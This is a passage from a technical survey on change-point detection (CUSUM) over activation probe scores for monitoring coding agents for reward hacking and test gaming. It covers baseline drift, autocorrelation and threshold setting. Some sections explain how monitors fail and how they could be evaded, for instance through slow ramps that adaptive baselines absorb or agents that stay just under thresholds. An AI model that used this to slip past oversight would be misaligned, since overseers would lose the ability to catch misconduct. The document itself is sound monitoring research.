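Ordinary reasoning can contain the kind of abrupt change that a change detector is designed to detect. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interrupted models after each reasoning step, asked for a provisional answer and measured the entropy of its token probabilities. The entropy stayed high while the model explored, then fell abruptly to a low level. The fall came 30% to 34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52% to 56% of the way through on hard ones.

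The averaged curve exaggerates how abruptly entropy falls, because Xu and colleagues aligned the traces at their steepest drop, which would produce a step even in random noise. But accuracy rose from under 20% to over 60% at the same point, so a real change occurred there. They ran a CUSUM on the entropy to detect this change and end the reasoning once the model had settled, which saved 11.1% of tokens at an average accuracy of 63.1%. A monitor that used the same signal to detect misconduct would have to ignore this healthy change, whose timing can't be fixed in advance because it depends on how hard the problem is.

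Changes in activations seem to be frequent and reversible. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) took the activation at the end of each sentence of reasoning, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted a model that switches between several regimes, each with its own rule for how one activation leads to the next. The reasoning models' activations moved among about five regimes. The probability of staying in the same regime for the next sentence was close to 0.8, so a regime lasted about five sentences on average.

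A stream that switches in this way can still be stationary. If the same regimes keep returning with the same probabilities, the long-run distribution is fixed, and a CUSUM has little time to climb during five high-scoring sentences. Problems arise when a phase lasts much longer, such as 20 steps of debugging, or never returns.

### A reward-hacking score inside an agent

Wilhelm and Kao tested how a moving baseline affects prediction, using activation scores from agents in a text game. At each step they predicted whether the next action would be bad, which included invalid and counterproductive moves as well as cheating. Across the Qwen agents, 53% of next actions were bad, so a random ranking of steps would have an average precision of 0.530. The activation score for reward hacking reached 0.549 on its own, and the entropy of the model's token probabilities reached 0.632. Combining both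 with facts about the situation, such as the step number, the type of the previous action and whether the game was offering a way to cheat, raised average precision to 0.693.

Activations did better on the narrower question of whether the agent was about to cheat. Only 2.5% of next actions were cheating, so random scoring would give an average precision of about 0.025. The activation score alone reached 0.134, and adding entropy raised this to 0.156. Adding the situation as well lowered it to 0.137, so context does not always help. These results pool agents with different training, and one of them did most of the cheating. The score may work partly by recognising that agent, which would not help detect when an agent changes.

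A normal level for the score was hard to establish. The agents that Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned only on harmless examples had average scores of 0.005 for Llama, 0.075 for Falcon and 0.495 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second Qwen agent, whose training data included a small share of reward hacking, cheated in 4.9% of its actions, compared with 0.3% for the harmless one, yet its average score was lower, at 0.283. A CUSUM with the harmless agent's baseline would have drifted further down on the agent that cheated more. The score also did not reliably rise in the tokens before a risky action.

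### What a wrong baseline costs

The Gaussian example shows how much accuracy a detector needs. The engineer assumes a healthy mean of 0 and keeps the reference value of 0.5 and the threshold of 7.35. Suppose that the healthy mean is really something else, and that misconduct raises it by 1 from there. With the threshold held fixed, Siegmund's approximation gives these values:

| True healthy mean | ARL | Detection delay |
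|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 12.5 million | 73 |
| −0.25 | about 316,000 | 26 |
| 0 (as assumed) | 10,000 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 520 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 8 |

A baseline that is a quarter of a standard deviation too low makes false alarms 19 times as frequent. A baseline that is too high delays detection instead, and an engineer might not notice the error until the detector missed a change.

When the signal is weak, an even smaller shift in the baseline can cause frequent false alarms. In the coding run, misconduct raises the score by only half a standard deviation, so the reference value is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the healthy mean. If a new subtask raises the healthy score by that much, the ARL falls from 1.9 million tokens to about 610. The 130,000 honest tokens would then produce about 200 false alarms if the detector restarted after each alarm.

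The engineer can guard against drift in the healthy mean by raising the reference value. In the table's example, a value of 0.75 keeps the ARL at 10,000 or more even if the mean drifts up to 0.25, but it raises the delay from 15 observations to 26 when the baseline is correct. Guarding against a drift of 0.5 requires a reference value of 1, which raises the delay to 73. If the reference value were any higher, a misbehaving agent's average score would fall below it, and detection would depend on chance. A fixed baseline therefore works only if the healthy mean drifts by much less than the change to be detected.

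### Taking the baseline from the start of the run

Each run could supply its own baseline. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* applies a CUSUM to token entropy to detect hostile text. Its baseline is the median token entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede every conversation, and its scale is the typical distance from that median. It uses these two measures because a few extreme tokens hardly affect them.

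This works reasonably well on short prompts. With a Llama 2 model, about 80% of the alarms came inside the hostile text, the other 20% came on harmless prompts, and none came in the ordinary part of a hostile prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* attributes this to ordinary requests having roughly the same entropies as the system prompt, but notes that a shift in ordinary traffic could require recalibration.

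A short opening also gives an imprecise estimate of the baseline, and the error persists for the entire run. The mean of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1, and a baseline that is too low by this amount cuts the ARL in the Gaussian example from 10,000 to about 2,800. If a 2,000-token opening carries only as much information as 20 independent scores, the standard error is 0.22, and a baseline that is too low by that amount cuts the ARL to about 700.

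Long agent sessions raise a further doubt, because the opening may not resemble what follows. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding-agent sessions for *ContextEcho* and tested how the accumulated context changed a model's manner. At several points, they copied the context and added an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant style. In one 9,643-step session, the answers scored on average 0.72 points lower than answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. The gap was present at the first point measured and persisted through five compactions.

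These are ratings of text, and activations may behave differently. If activations follow the same pattern, a baseline taken from the system prompt would be wrong for almost the whole run, while one taken from the first stretch of real work might stay valid. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled text or text from an unrelated session shifted the model about as much, so having real work in the context seems to matter more than the time spent on it.

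A run's own opening also hides an agent that is inclined to cheat from step 1, because its high score becomes the baseline.

### A baseline for each mode

If a healthy agent alternates between recognisable modes, the engineer can give each mode its own baseline. Guo and Su (2025) did this in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* for systems that predict the movements of nearby traffic. The prediction errors formed two overlapping groups, one low and one high, and the high group made up 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the data and the predictor. Their version of CUSUM assigns each new error to the more probable group and adjusts its threshold to the recent spread of errors in that group. It detected unfamiliar traffic faster and with fewer false alarms than versions that did not adapt.

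Guo and Su infer the mode from the same number that the detector monitors, because the visible scene did not reliably indicate the mode. This is risky when monitoring an agent. If debugging normally raises the probe score, an agent that starts gaming its tests may look like one that has started debugging, and the monitor will wrongly apply the more tolerant baseline.

An agent's mode is easier to observe than a driver's, since the monitor can detect whether the agent is reading a file, editing one or answering the user. Liang and colleagues found that the type of action also affected which properties of the hidden states distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Labels based on the action avoid the circularity but are coarse. In the coding example, repairing the module and rewriting the tests would both be labelled as edits.

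The regimes that Harrasse and colleagues found in activations might provide finer labels. However, their method assigns each sentence to a regime using the whole trace, including later sentences. A live monitor would have to use past sentences alone. It would also need enough healthy data for every regime, and a rule for handling regimes that don't appear in that data.

### Monitoring the errors of a predictor

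A third remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and run the detector on the prediction errors, which leave out any healthy movement that was predicted correctly. Dubey's monitor does this with step records. There is evidence that activations are also predictable enough for this method. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features active at one token help to reconstruct the activations at later tokens, and that this effect disappears when the order is shuffled. Lubana and colleagues built a tool for interpreting models that splits each activation into a part predicted by the context and a part that is new. The new part would be a natural input for a change detector.

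The difficulty is that a good predictor adapts to misconduct as well. Suppose that it expects each score to deviate from the healthy mean by a fraction φ of the previous deviation. If misconduct raises the average score by δ, the first error after the change averages δ, and every later error averages only

δ(1 − φ).

If a predictor weights the last score by φ = 0.8, a lasting rise of 1 in the score adds 1 to the first prediction error but only 0.2 to each later one. A predictor that repeats the last score has φ = 1, so the rise shows up in only one error. More powerful predictors have the same weakness in a subtler form, because once the context contains twenty lines of a rewritten test, the twenty-first is easy to predict.

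The prediction error also jumps when a new subtask begins, such as when the user asks for something different, even though nothing has gone wrong. This remedy therefore removes gradual healthy movement but leaves abrupt healthy movement in place.

### Conditioning on context

The monitor could also use the context to estimate the expected score at each moment. Wilhelm and Kao's predictor does this in a simple way, and so did Liang and colleagues when they compared hidden states only between runs at the same turn. Liang and colleagues used their measurements to decide when an agent should think for longer, which raised its success rate on customer-service tasks from 24.1% to 39.6%. A signal can apparently remain useful when the baseline changes during a run, if the comparison accounts for the change.

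Lu and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much context can explain. A regression on the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next response's position on the assistant axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous response. The latest message therefore largely determines the position, regardless of where the conversation was before, so a monitor could compute an expected position for each new message.

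If the same held for a misconduct probe, conditioning would speed up detection as well as prevent false alarms. Removing 53% to 77% of the variance multiplies the divergence of a given shift by about two to four, and shortens the detection delay by the same factor. The gain would probably be smaller for a coding agent. The regression covered conversations about therapy, philosophy, writing and code together, so some of the variance it explained must come from differences between these topics. A long agent run may also contain only five user messages, with most of the context made up of tool outputs and the agent's own text.

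Using the agent's own text to predict the score is dangerous, because if the agent writes that it will now adjust the tests, it has supplied an explanation for its own high score. Restricting the context to input from outside the agent helps, but a hostile web page also comes from outside. If the page contains an instruction to leak a password, that instruction predicts the rise in the score very well, and a detector that subtracts everything predictable will subtract the attack. The monitor has to distinguish which parts of the context are entitled to change the agent's behaviour. In the coding example, the user's request at step 21 is, but a comment in a file is not.

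### Adaptive baselines and the slow ramp

The simplest remedy lets the baseline follow the score, as an exponential moving average B that gives the latest score a small weight α. The CUSUM then accumulates sₜ − Bₜ₋₁ − k. Suppose that the average score rises steadily by *r* per token. The baseline follows, but it lags behind. The gap L grows until the baseline recovers as much per token as the score gains, which happens when αL = *r*, so

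L = r/α.

The detector uses only this gap, however far the score has risen. If *r* is less than αk, the gap never reaches the reference value and the CUSUM keeps drifting down.

For example, suppose α is 1/2,000, so that the baseline's memory is about 2,000 tokens, or one agent step. Suppose also that misconduct raises the score by one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5, and the threshold allows one false alarm per 1.9 million tokens. If the rise is sudden, the detector raises the alarm after about 26 tokens, before the baseline has moved much. If the same rise takes ten steps, or 20,000 tokens, *r* is 0.00005 and the gap is only 0.1 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm during the rise is then about one in ten. Afterwards the baseline catches up with the score, and the detector treats misconduct as normal. A detector with a frozen baseline would almost certainly have raised the alarm before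 the rise was half complete.

A longer memory would catch this ramp but follow healthy drift more slowly. A sudden healthy change, such as a new subtask that lifts the score by one standard deviation, sets off an alarm with either memory. An adaptive baseline separates fast changes from slow ones, but speed is a poor guide to whether a change is harmful. The moving limits in Helm and colleagues' control chart for groups of agents similarly absorbed a gradual corruption.

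An adversary can exploit an adaptive baseline. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) considers simulated agents that know the detection thresholds and try to stay just below the CUSUM threshold. Such an agent can misbehave only a little if the baseline is fixed, but it can misbehave as much as it likes if the baseline adapts and it increases its misbehavior slowly enough. It is unclear whether a language model could control its own probe score this precisely.

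Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, instead freezes the baseline when the agent starts work. In one simulation, the baseline came from the first 50 tool calls, 72% of which used safe tools. The agent later drifted to using moderately risky tools for 70% of its calls, without breaking any rule. In all the experiments, comparison with the frozen baseline detected the drift between 9 and 258 steps after it began. But the simulated agents had no legitimate reason to change, so this was an easy test for a frozen baseline. A compromise would be to let the baseline adapt but limit how far it can move from its starting value. A gradual drift would then become detectable once it passed that limit, which the engineer would have to set based on how far healthy runs move.

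### The missing measurement

Every remedy requires knowing how much the score changes during a normal run, and no published study appears to have measured this for activations in long agent runs. Wilhelm and Kao come closest, but they report averages over all of an agent's steps, which do not show how the score changes within a run.

This would be straightforward to measure. Researchers would choose a probe in advance and record its score over several hundred runs of at least 100,000 tokens in which people or reliable tests had confirmed that the agent behaved well. They would divide each run into blocks about as long as the intended detection delay, average the score in each block, and calculate how much these averages vary beyond what noise alone would produce. Then they would compare that variation with δ, the rise in the probe's mean score when an agent misbehaves. If the reference value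 is halfway between the mean scores for good behavior and misbehavior, a fixed baseline is safe only if nearly all the variation in well-behaved runs stays well below δ/2.

If the movement exceeds the limit, the researchers could repeat the calculation, adjusting for the type of action, the position in the run and the user's latest request, to see which adjustment brings it below. The recordings should include pairs of runs in which the agent makes the same edit to a test file, once because the user asked for it and once to hide a failure. If the score rises equally in both, no choice of baseline will separate them, and the engineer needs a different probe.

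## Dependence between observations and the choice of clock

A score with a stable baseline can still cause too many false alarms if neighbouring values rise and fall together. Ten high scores in a row are strong evidence of a change if the scores are independent, but not if the first high score made the other nine likely. Autocorrelation at lag *k* measures this dependence as the correlation between scores *k* observations apart.

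### Why neighbouring scores resemble each other

Activations at nearby tokens share most of their context, and some of what they encode changes slowly. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the autocorrelation of a layer's activations, meaning how similar they are at different token distances, in five open models reading ordinary text. The autocorrelation fell slowly with distance, and its sum over all distances was larger in deeper layers. Removing one of the features that stayed active for many tokens lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, while removing a short-lived feature changed it by at most 0.7%. The scores of a probe that relies on a persistent feature, such as the topic, will therefore probably stay correlated across many tokens. However, these figures describe whole activation vectors, and the single direction that a probe reads could be more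 or less persistent.

Generated text adds to the correlation because each token becomes input for the next. Once an agent has rewritten half of a test, it tends to rewrite the other half. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) describes the same feedback between turns of a conversation, where each reply depends on everything before it and shapes the user's next message.

The probe's own smoothing also makes its scores correlated. Two neighbouring averages over 16 tokens share 15 of their scores, so their correlation is 0.94 even if the raw scores are independent. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves more generally that, with independent data, scores from overlapping windows of length *g* can depend on each other up to *g* − 1 observations apart. This correlation loses little evidence in the long run, because averaging cuts the variance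 of each score to a sixteenth and the correlation then multiplies the variance of a long sum by sixteen, so the two effects cancel. But an engineer who treats the smoothed scores as independent will set the threshold far too low.

Some scores depend much less on their previous values. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a median lag-one autocorrelation of 0.061 for token entropy, which is computed from output probabilities. The answers were short, though, and in a 15-token answer the estimate has to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from noise.

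### What the correlation costs

Return to the Gaussian example, in which the mean rises from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose now that each score keeps a fraction φ of the previous score's deviation from the mean, plus fresh noise. The autocorrelation at lag *k* is then φᵏ, and the variance of a long sum is larger than for independent scores by the factor

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

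For φ = 0.9 the factor is 19.

The old CUSUM threshold of 7.35 is too low when successive scores are correlated. A healthy score exceeds 1.5 standard deviations about 7% of the time, and when it reaches that level, its neighbours tend to be high as well. With a reference value of ½, the 21 scores around such a point add about 8.6 to the CUSUM on average, which is enough to cause a false alarm. If the scores were independent, only the one high score would be expected to raise the CUSUM.

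The engineer has to raise the threshold to restore the ARL. For correlated Gaussian scores, the exponent *w* that links the threshold to the ARL is twice the downward drift divided by the long-run variance, or 2 × ½ / 19 = 1/19. The CUSUM still climbs by ½ per observation after the change, so the information rate falls from ½ nat to ½ × 1/19 = 1/38 nat. The first-order delay at an ARL of 10,000 therefore rises from about 18 observations to 9.21 × 38, or about 350.

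That figure is too pessimistic, because the first-order formula omits constants that grow with the correlation. Siegmund's fuller formula, with the variance multiplied by 19, gives about 175. The table applies both formulas to several levels of correlation. The last column is for the coding run, where the score rises by half a standard deviation and the ARL is 1.9 million tokens.

| Lag-one correlation | Variance factor | First-order delay | Delay by Siegmund's formula | Coding run, in tokens |
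|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18 | 15 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55 | 39 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 350 | 175 | 1,300 |
| 0.98 | 99 | 1,800 | 600 | 5,400 |

The last row roughly matches the earlier assumption that 2,000 tokens carry as much information as 20 independent ones. Correlation this strong slows detection, but the CUSUM would still stop the coding agent within three of its 35 bad steps if the baseline is stable and the engineer has measured the correlation correctly.

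### Subtracting the predictable part

Monitoring prediction errors, which the previous section considered as a remedy for a moving baseline, is also a common response to autocorrelation. Here the error is eₙ = Xₙ − φXₙ₋₁. In this example the errors are independent, with a variance of 1 − φ² = 0.19, so the standard false-alarm calculations apply again. As before, only the first error shows the full rise of 1. Each later error rises by 1 − φ = 0.1 and therefore provides

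0.1² / (2 × 0.19) = 1/38 nat,

exactly the information rate of the CUSUM on the raw scores. Prediction makes the threshold easier to set but does not create evidence.

The first error provides 1/(2 × 0.19), or 2.6 nats, as much as the next hundred errors together. An ordinary CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.1 captures only about 0.5 nats of this. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for the whole pattern, one large error followed by many small ones, at every possible starting point in a moving window. In simulations, this worked about as well as a properly tuned CUSUM on the errors and was more likely to identify when the change happened.

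If the sudden rise is larger, the first error can be enough to detect it. A jump of two standard deviations provides 10.5 nats at once, more than the 9.2 that an ARL of 10,000 requires. Strong correlation can therefore speed up detection of an abrupt change, because a jump stands out in a smooth stream.

A gradual change has no such jump. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, consider a constant push added to every score, which gradually raises the mean. They point out that this reduces to the problem with independent scores, so correlation becomes irrelevant. The result is consistent with the table because it holds only when the push is measured against the unpredictable noise. A push of 0.1 per observation eventually raises the mean by 1, but each observation still provides only 1/38 nat.

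They mainly study changes in the correlation itself, which an agent stuck in a loop might produce. In simulations, CUSUM detected such changes slightly faster than Shiryaev-Roberts. A CUSUM that only adds up scores minus a constant could miss them, because the average score may not change.

### A measured case

Itkin measured the autocorrelation of a detector's score in the study of false passages, which used text features and output probabilities instead of activations. On clean text, the recurrent network's score had a lag-one correlation of 0.94. Its correlation time, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of a long sum, was about 22 tokens. Several input features were windowed or cumulative, and the network added its own memory.

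The exponent *w* estimated from the detector's actual false alarms was 0.044, compared with 0.95 from the distribution of single scores, a difference of the same factor of 22. With the smaller exponent, the first-order formula for dependent data predicts a delay of about 126 tokens at an ARL of 100, but the actual delay was 11.5 tokens among the onsets the detector caught.

Itkin attributes the discrepancy to detection being faster than the correlation time. The formula describes a detector that accumulates evidence over many correlation times, so that slow swings in the score average out, but 11 tokens is hardly long enough for one swing. The alarm comes almost immediately if the score happens to be high when a false passage begins, but the passage may end before the alarm if the score is low. This would explain why the detector caught only 24% of false passages but caught those quickly.

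Two other causes probably contribute. First, an ARL of 100 covers fewer than five correlation times, so the constants that the first-order formula omits are large. Siegmund's formula with the same inflated variance gives a delay of about 28 tokens, although it is also unreliable on such a short scale. Second, the observed delay excludes misses, and most answers were too short for a delay of 126 tokens, so the comparison favours the detector.

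The penalty still applies to an agent whose behaviour changes faintly and for a long time. The coding agent's 70,000 bad tokens would span more than 3,000 correlation times of 22 tokens each. The slow swings average out over that many tokens, so the long-run variance is the right quantity to use.

### The general theory

Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's theory to dependent observations in 1998, and Itkin's prediction relies on that work. The detector now asks how probable each score is given all the earlier ones:

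zₙ = ln [ f₁(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) / f₀(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) ].

If the average of these increments after the change settles at a constant I, the shortest possible delay is again about ln(ARL)/I for rare false alarms, and a CUSUM on *z* attains it to first order. Polunchenko and Raghavan's condition for this result concerns the probability that the average over *n* observations misses I by more than a given margin. The sum of these probabilities over all *n* must be finite for every margin. The autoregressive scores in the example satisfy this condition, but nobody has checked it for a probe score in a long agent run.

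Cooper and Meyn express I as a relative entropy rate. This is the limit, as *n* grows, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of a sequence of *n* observations, divided by *n*. For independent observations, it equals the divergence between the two distributions of a single observation.

A hidden Markov model may suit activations. In this model, each score depends on an unseen mode, such as exploring or debugging, that changes at random. To compute *z*, the detector keeps a probability for every mode, updates these probabilities with each score, and averages the modes' predictions. The exactly optimal alarm rule depends on all these probabilities, and Cooper and Meyn describe computing this rule as intractable outside very special cases. They instead look for the best CUSUM within a chosen family of CUSUMs whose increments can use the last few observations.

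In *Detecting Changes in Hidden Markov Models*, Moustakides (2019) exactly solved the narrower problem of maximising the chance of an alarm at the first altered observation. The optimal rule is a Shewhart limit on a likelihood ratio that averages over the hidden mode. The model is simplified by assuming independent observations before the change. The rule does not accumulate evidence across observations, so it would be a poor choice for detecting a faint shift.

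The same paper considers the case where whatever causes the change can observe the hidden mode and time the change accordingly. In its example, a test that ignores this possibility performs much worse when the change is timed this way, while a test designed for it performs only slightly worse than necessary when the change is not. This favours the second test for monitoring an agent, because the agent's full internal state influences when misconduct begins and the monitor observes only one projection of that state.

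### Scores that decay in seconds

A detector can discount past evidence by observation count or by elapsed time. A CUSUM subtracts its reference value once per observation, regardless of the time between observations. Other monitors use a score that decays with a half-life in seconds. The two approaches are equivalent for a sensor that reports at a fixed rate, but they differ for an agent, which may take one second over an action or wait ten minutes for somebody's approval.

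Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested how the time between actions affects a monitor of agent telemetry by replaying 20 recorded runs of a coding agent with different intervals between actions. Each run had 25 to 59 actions. The monitor computed a "frustration" score from the agent's stated thoughts, tool calls and results. Bad events raised the score, and any excess over its resting level halved every 150 seconds. The monitor raised an alarm at every action where the score was at least 0.7.

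| Seconds between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agent behaved identically in every replay. At intervals of up to one second, the score stayed above the threshold for the rest of the run after first crossing it. At intervals of a minute or more, the monitor almost never raised an alarm.

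The half-life explains both results. With 1.5 seconds between actions, the score keeps more than 99% of its excess from one action to the next, so its memory is about 140 actions, longer than any of the runs. With 60 seconds between actions, it keeps 76%, and its memory is about four actions. Modgil also built a simpler score that has the same half-life and threshold and adds 0.15 for each action that returns an error. At 60-second intervals, this score levels off at 0.62 even if every action returns an error, which is below the threshold, so it can never raise an alarm.

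A CUSUM on the same errors raised identical alarms at every interval in all 20 runs, because its formula counts observations and does not include time. It was still a poor detector, with 26 alarms plotted for runs of at most 59 actions. Its reference value, the amount subtracted per action, was 0.10. This was too low for agents whose error rates ranged from 9% to 64%, so the statistic drifted upwards in nearly every run.

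Modgil also tried raising an alarm only when the frustration score crossed 0.7 from below, then raising no more until it had fallen below 0.5. This limited each run to at most three alarms. It did not help at long intervals, where the score never reached 0.7.

The experiment grew out of a mistake in an earlier paper, where Modgil's software passed an elapsed time of zero between actions, so the score never decayed. The second version of *Bistable by Construction* corrects further errors. Five live runs had a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, which falls in the range where the monitor alarms constantly. The first version said that a logging hook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recorded these times, but they came from a simple loop around a small model, gpt-5.4-mini. Modgil therefore withdrew the claim that real coding agents in general work at this pace. A companion paper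 found that a production system with frontier models acted more slowly, and that its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence to saturate the score.

### Tokens, steps and turns

Suppose the coding agent runs a test suite for ten minutes and receives an error log of 6,000 tokens. A token-rate detector that scores everything in the context treats the log as 6,000 observations, three times as many as an ordinary step. If error messages raise the average score by 0.35 and the reference value is 0.25, the CUSUM gains 600 from this log. At a correlation of 0.9, the coding run needs a threshold of only about 360, so the log alone causes a false alarm. If the log instead leaves the score at its baseline, it subtracts up to 1,500 and erases any accumulated evidence. Pausing the CUSUM on tokens that the agent did not write avoids both problems.

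A step-rate detector makes one observation of the same log. It should average only the agent's own tokens, because otherwise the log's tokens outweigh the few hundred in which the agent decides what to do next. It should also give less weight to short steps, whose averages are noisier.

Larger units also reduce correlation. Larsen and colleagues explain that observations become correlated when they are sampled faster than the process absorbs a disturbance. At a token correlation of 0.9, the averages of two neighbouring 2,000-token steps have a correlation of only about 0.002. The average of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a shift of 0.5 is about five standard deviations. A simple limit on step averages, with the same ARL of 1.9 million tokens, would detect the coding agent's change at the end of its first bad step about 98% of the time. That takes 2,000 tokens, compared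 with 1,300 for the token-rate CUSUM, so checking every token saves less than half a step when the change is lasting.

This calculation assumes that the correlation dies out within a step. But a phase of debugging can last for many steps, and averaging within each step does not remove the correlation between them. Correlation can remain strong even between turns. Schessl measured 66 text-based metrics in 202 conversations and found mean lag-one autocorrelations from −0.39 to 0.92, with the highest values for metrics that accumulate over the conversation. By Schessl's conservative formula, 500 turns with an autocorrelation of 0.94 are equivalent to only about 15 independent turns. One user supplied 79% of the data, so the exact values may not generalise, but the results show that a coarser clock does not guarantee independence.

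With one observation per turn, the error log is only a small part of one observation, and the whole coding run provides just five, so the detector has almost nothing to accumulate. A turn clock makes more sense for a dialogue in which every turn is short.

A monitor whose score decays with wall-clock time would lose evidence before the log arrived. With a half-life of 150 seconds, only a sixteenth of the excess score remains after ten minutes, although the agent has done nothing to justify the reduction. The log's tokens then arrive nearly all at once, because a model processes its input in parallel.

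The unit also determines what a false-alarm limit means. An ARL of 1.9 million tokens is 950 steps of 2,000 tokens, but only about 240 steps if verbose tools lengthen each step to 8,000 tokens. An engineer who cares about interruptions per task should therefore check the false-alarm rate per run, whichever clock the detector uses.

The delay in seconds still matters when the harm happens in real time, such as when data is leaving a server. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that engineers must derive a deployment's limits from its requirements and observation clock, and that a limit on physical time needs timestamps. An engineer can run the CUSUM on steps and convert the delay to seconds afterwards. A delay of eight steps is about 12 seconds at the pace of Modgil's live runs, but eight minutes if each step takes a minute.

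An engineer can run token-rate and step-rate detectors side by side to catch both brief misconduct and lasting changes. Doubling the ARL of each detector keeps the overall false-alarm rate about the same and, to first order, requires only ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of extra evidence per detector.

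## Whether a threshold can be certified from the runs available

Operators pay for false alarms by the run, because each one halts a harmless agent or takes up a reviewer's time. An average run length (ARL) in tokens does not show this cost directly. If the time to a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, a harmless run of L tokens contains a false alarm with probability

1 − exp(−L/ARL).

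With an ARL of one million tokens, a 200,000-token run has an 18% chance of a false alarm. A company with 1,000 such runs a day would have to deal with about 180 false alarms daily. Reducing the chance to 1% requires an ARL of about 20 million tokens.

The exponential assumption is sound when the scores are independent and the baseline is stable, because each climb of the CUSUM from zero is then an independent trial (*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, 2026). *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that the assumption holds in the limit of high thresholds. In the simulations in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), it was already accurate at an ARL of about 200.

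The table applies the formula to the coding example, with Siegmund's approximation for the delay.

| ARL in tokens | Harmless 200,000-token runs with a false alarm | Delay in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 86 |
| 1.9 million | 10% | 91 |
| 20 million | 1% | 110 |
| 200 million | 0.1% | 128 |

Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 18% to 1% adds 24 tokens to the detection delay, about a hundredth of an agent step. This is an increase of about a fifth under Lorden's first-order formula, in which the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the average run length to a false alarm (ARL), because ln(20 million) is 16.8 and ln(1 million) is 13.8. An engineer can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a run of fixed length without using the ARL. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) calculates thresholds for this.

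### Heavy tails and unusual runs

Stricter limits in this table require only modestly higher thresholds because the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, at a rate set by the exponent *w*. If the CUSUM's increments have a heavy upper tail, no such exponent exists. *Generalized Analysis of a Distributed Energy Efficient Algorithm for Change Detection* (2009), a study of sensor networks, shows that heavy tails make false alarms much more probable, because one extreme value can carry the CUSUM over the threshold.

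Suppose the chance that an increment exceeds *x* falls as 1/x³. At high thresholds, nearly every false alarm then comes from a single huge increment, so making false alarms 20 times rarer requires raising the threshold by a factor of 2.7 (the cube root of 20). The delay grows by the same factor, instead of by a fifth.

A true log-likelihood ratio often avoids the problem of heavy tails. For two Pareto distributions, a standard heavy-tailed family, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of the score, so its tail is light. A CUSUM that subtracts a constant from the raw score keeps any heavy tails the score has. An engineer can cap the increments, which discards some evidence, but no published study appears to have measured how heavy the tails of a probe score are in long agent runs.

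Capping does not help with harmless runs that differ from the rest. In the coding example, a subtask that raises the healthy score by a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the ARL to about 870 tokens, even with a threshold set for an ARL of 20 million. If 2% of harmless runs contain 10,000 tokens of such work, at least 2% of harmless runs will set off an alarm.

An engineer needs many runs to tell whether unusual runs make up 2% or 0.2% of the total. Sixty million tokens from 300 runs provide only 300 chances to see an unusual run.

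### Setting the threshold on whole runs

A threshold that few steps exceed can still produce far too many warnings over a whole run. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on the activations of a robot-control model. The probe distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores in undisturbed episodes, but the probe still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings in each of those episodes. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since the robot often failed without any disturbance.

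The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, as E-valuator does. The simplest version uses the largest of the maxima from *m* harmless runs as the threshold. Suppose an engineer wants at most 5% of future harmless runs to exceed it. Let *q* be the level that exactly 5% of harmless runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if all *m* maxima fall below *q*, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence this probability can be at most 0.05, so

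m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4,

and she needs 59 runs. Gao derives the same figure for activation monitors. A limit of 10% takes 29 runs, a limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. At 200,000 tokens each, 299 runs contain about 60 million tokens, and somebody has to confirm that every run was harmless.

The calculation makes no assumption about tails or about dependence within a run, but it requires the runs to be independent of each other and to come from the same distribution as future ones. When runs are scarce, the threshold is conservative. On average, only one new run in 60 exceeds the largest of 59 maxima, so the real false-alarm rate is usually far below 5% and the monitor misses more changes than necessary. With 372 cases, Gao could use the twelfth-largest maximum with the same guarantee, which would raise the expected false-alarm rate to 3.2%.

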